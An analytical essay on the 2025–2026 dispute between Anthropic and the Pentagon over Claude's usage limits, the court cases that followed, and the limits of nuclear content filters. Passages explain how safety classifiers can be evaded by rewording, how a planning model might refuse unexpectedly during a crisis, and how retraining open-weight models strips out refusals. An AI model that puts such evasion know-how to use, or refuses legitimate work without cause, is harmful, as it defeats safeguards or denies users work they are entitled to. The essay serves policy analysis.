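### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That autumn the Pentagon discussed putting Anthropic's Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told the company to remove every usage limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not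 reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put a hypothetical question to Amodei during these talks, in early December. If hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them, would the company refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence. A defence official told The Washington Post that the meeting took place in January and that the hypothetical threat was an intercontinental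 ballistic missile.

Michael gave a less dramatic account in his sworn statement to the California court. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. Both sides could be partly right if Anthropic was willing to approve missile defence in advance but wanted a call about other exceptions.

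It is also unclear what a language model would do in such an attack, since specialised radar and fire-control software guides interceptors. But if Claude helped judge which tracks were real missiles, its output could also reach the officers who warn the President of a nuclear attack. An exception for missile defence could therefore bring Claude closer to a nuclear decision than most of the uses the two sides were arguing about.

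On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He warned that if the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

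Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws to label it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The judge also found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other, broader law by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority accepted that Anthropic might shape future versions of Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered necessary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges in the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not rely on old versions for ever.

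The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it.

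### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that an elected government, not a company, answers for the country's defence, and that commanders need to know their tools will work. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Michael's worry grew after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

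Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail and should not have to sell them for work they cannot do safely. A limit in a contract does not stop the government from defending the country, because the government can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the law was not meant to cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being labelled a threat.

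The Pentagon is right that nobody should have to telephone a supplier while missiles are in the air, but that is a reason to agree on limits and test the model's behavior beforehand rather than to have no limits. A planning model that unexpectedly refused a request during a crisis could leave its users less time to think. Anthropic has the better argument about its right to refuse a sale, but private negotiation is a poor way to decide how AI may affect nuclear planning. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set the rules for military AI. Congress had passed no such law when Google made its deal in April 2026.

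### Filters for nuclear content

Anthropic built its nuclear filter with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. NNSA specialists supplied signs that distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used these signs to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

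That figure does not separate missed dangers from false alarms. Suppose the filter missed 4% of dangerous questions. A user who tried 20 wordings of a question would then have a 56% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent. On a commercial service, the company could notice the blocked attempts and close the account, but Anthropic would not see them on Claude Gov.

The dispute also disrupted the cooperation. In March 2026 the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether this affected the filter.

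A filter that caught every question about weapon design would still miss most planning questions. A question about how to build a nuclear device has to mention special materials or how the parts fit together, but a planner might ask only which of 12 sites a missile can reach within 40 minutes and in what order to hit them. The wording and the right answer may be the same whether the missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the model may never receive that information.

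A filter that blocked all questions about missile launchers or strike times would make the model useless for conventional planning. One that blocked only the words "nuclear strike" would be easy to evade, as Touchent's board-game experiment suggests, and would hinder officers trying to work out how to prevent escalation. Chemical and biological filters have the same weakness. They may stop someone from getting scientific help with a poison, but a question about the wind over a town at dawn looks like an ordinary request for a weather forecast.

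### Ways around the terms

A company that cannot see how a customer uses its model would probably learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or a journalist. OpenAI is better placed to detect one, because it runs its own filters in the cloud and has staff with security clearance working with the government. But those staff would have to recognise nuclear planning among ordinary-looking questions. OpenAI says it could end the contract if it found a breach, but that would not undo advice the model had already given. Outsiders know even less, and in July 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon was not telling Congress or the public how it used these tools.

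The Pentagon can also replace a supplier that refuses. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Anthropic was not among them. A refusal can still delay the Pentagon and cost it money, but the work continues. In 2018 Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System. Fortune reported that nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the classified deal in 2026, but the company's leaders went ahead with it.

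Open-weight models are the easiest way around a company's terms. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computers. The developer cannot then close a user's account or switch on a filter, and users can retrain the model to remove many of its refusals. The licence may forbid military use, but the developer often won't know who has a copy. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's open-weight Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military use. One of the eight companies, Reflection, makes open-source AI, according to DW.

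Planners also don't need the most capable model to summarise reports or rank a list of sites. An army that wanted such help with nuclear planning could use an open-weight model on an isolated network, where no AI company could restrict its use.
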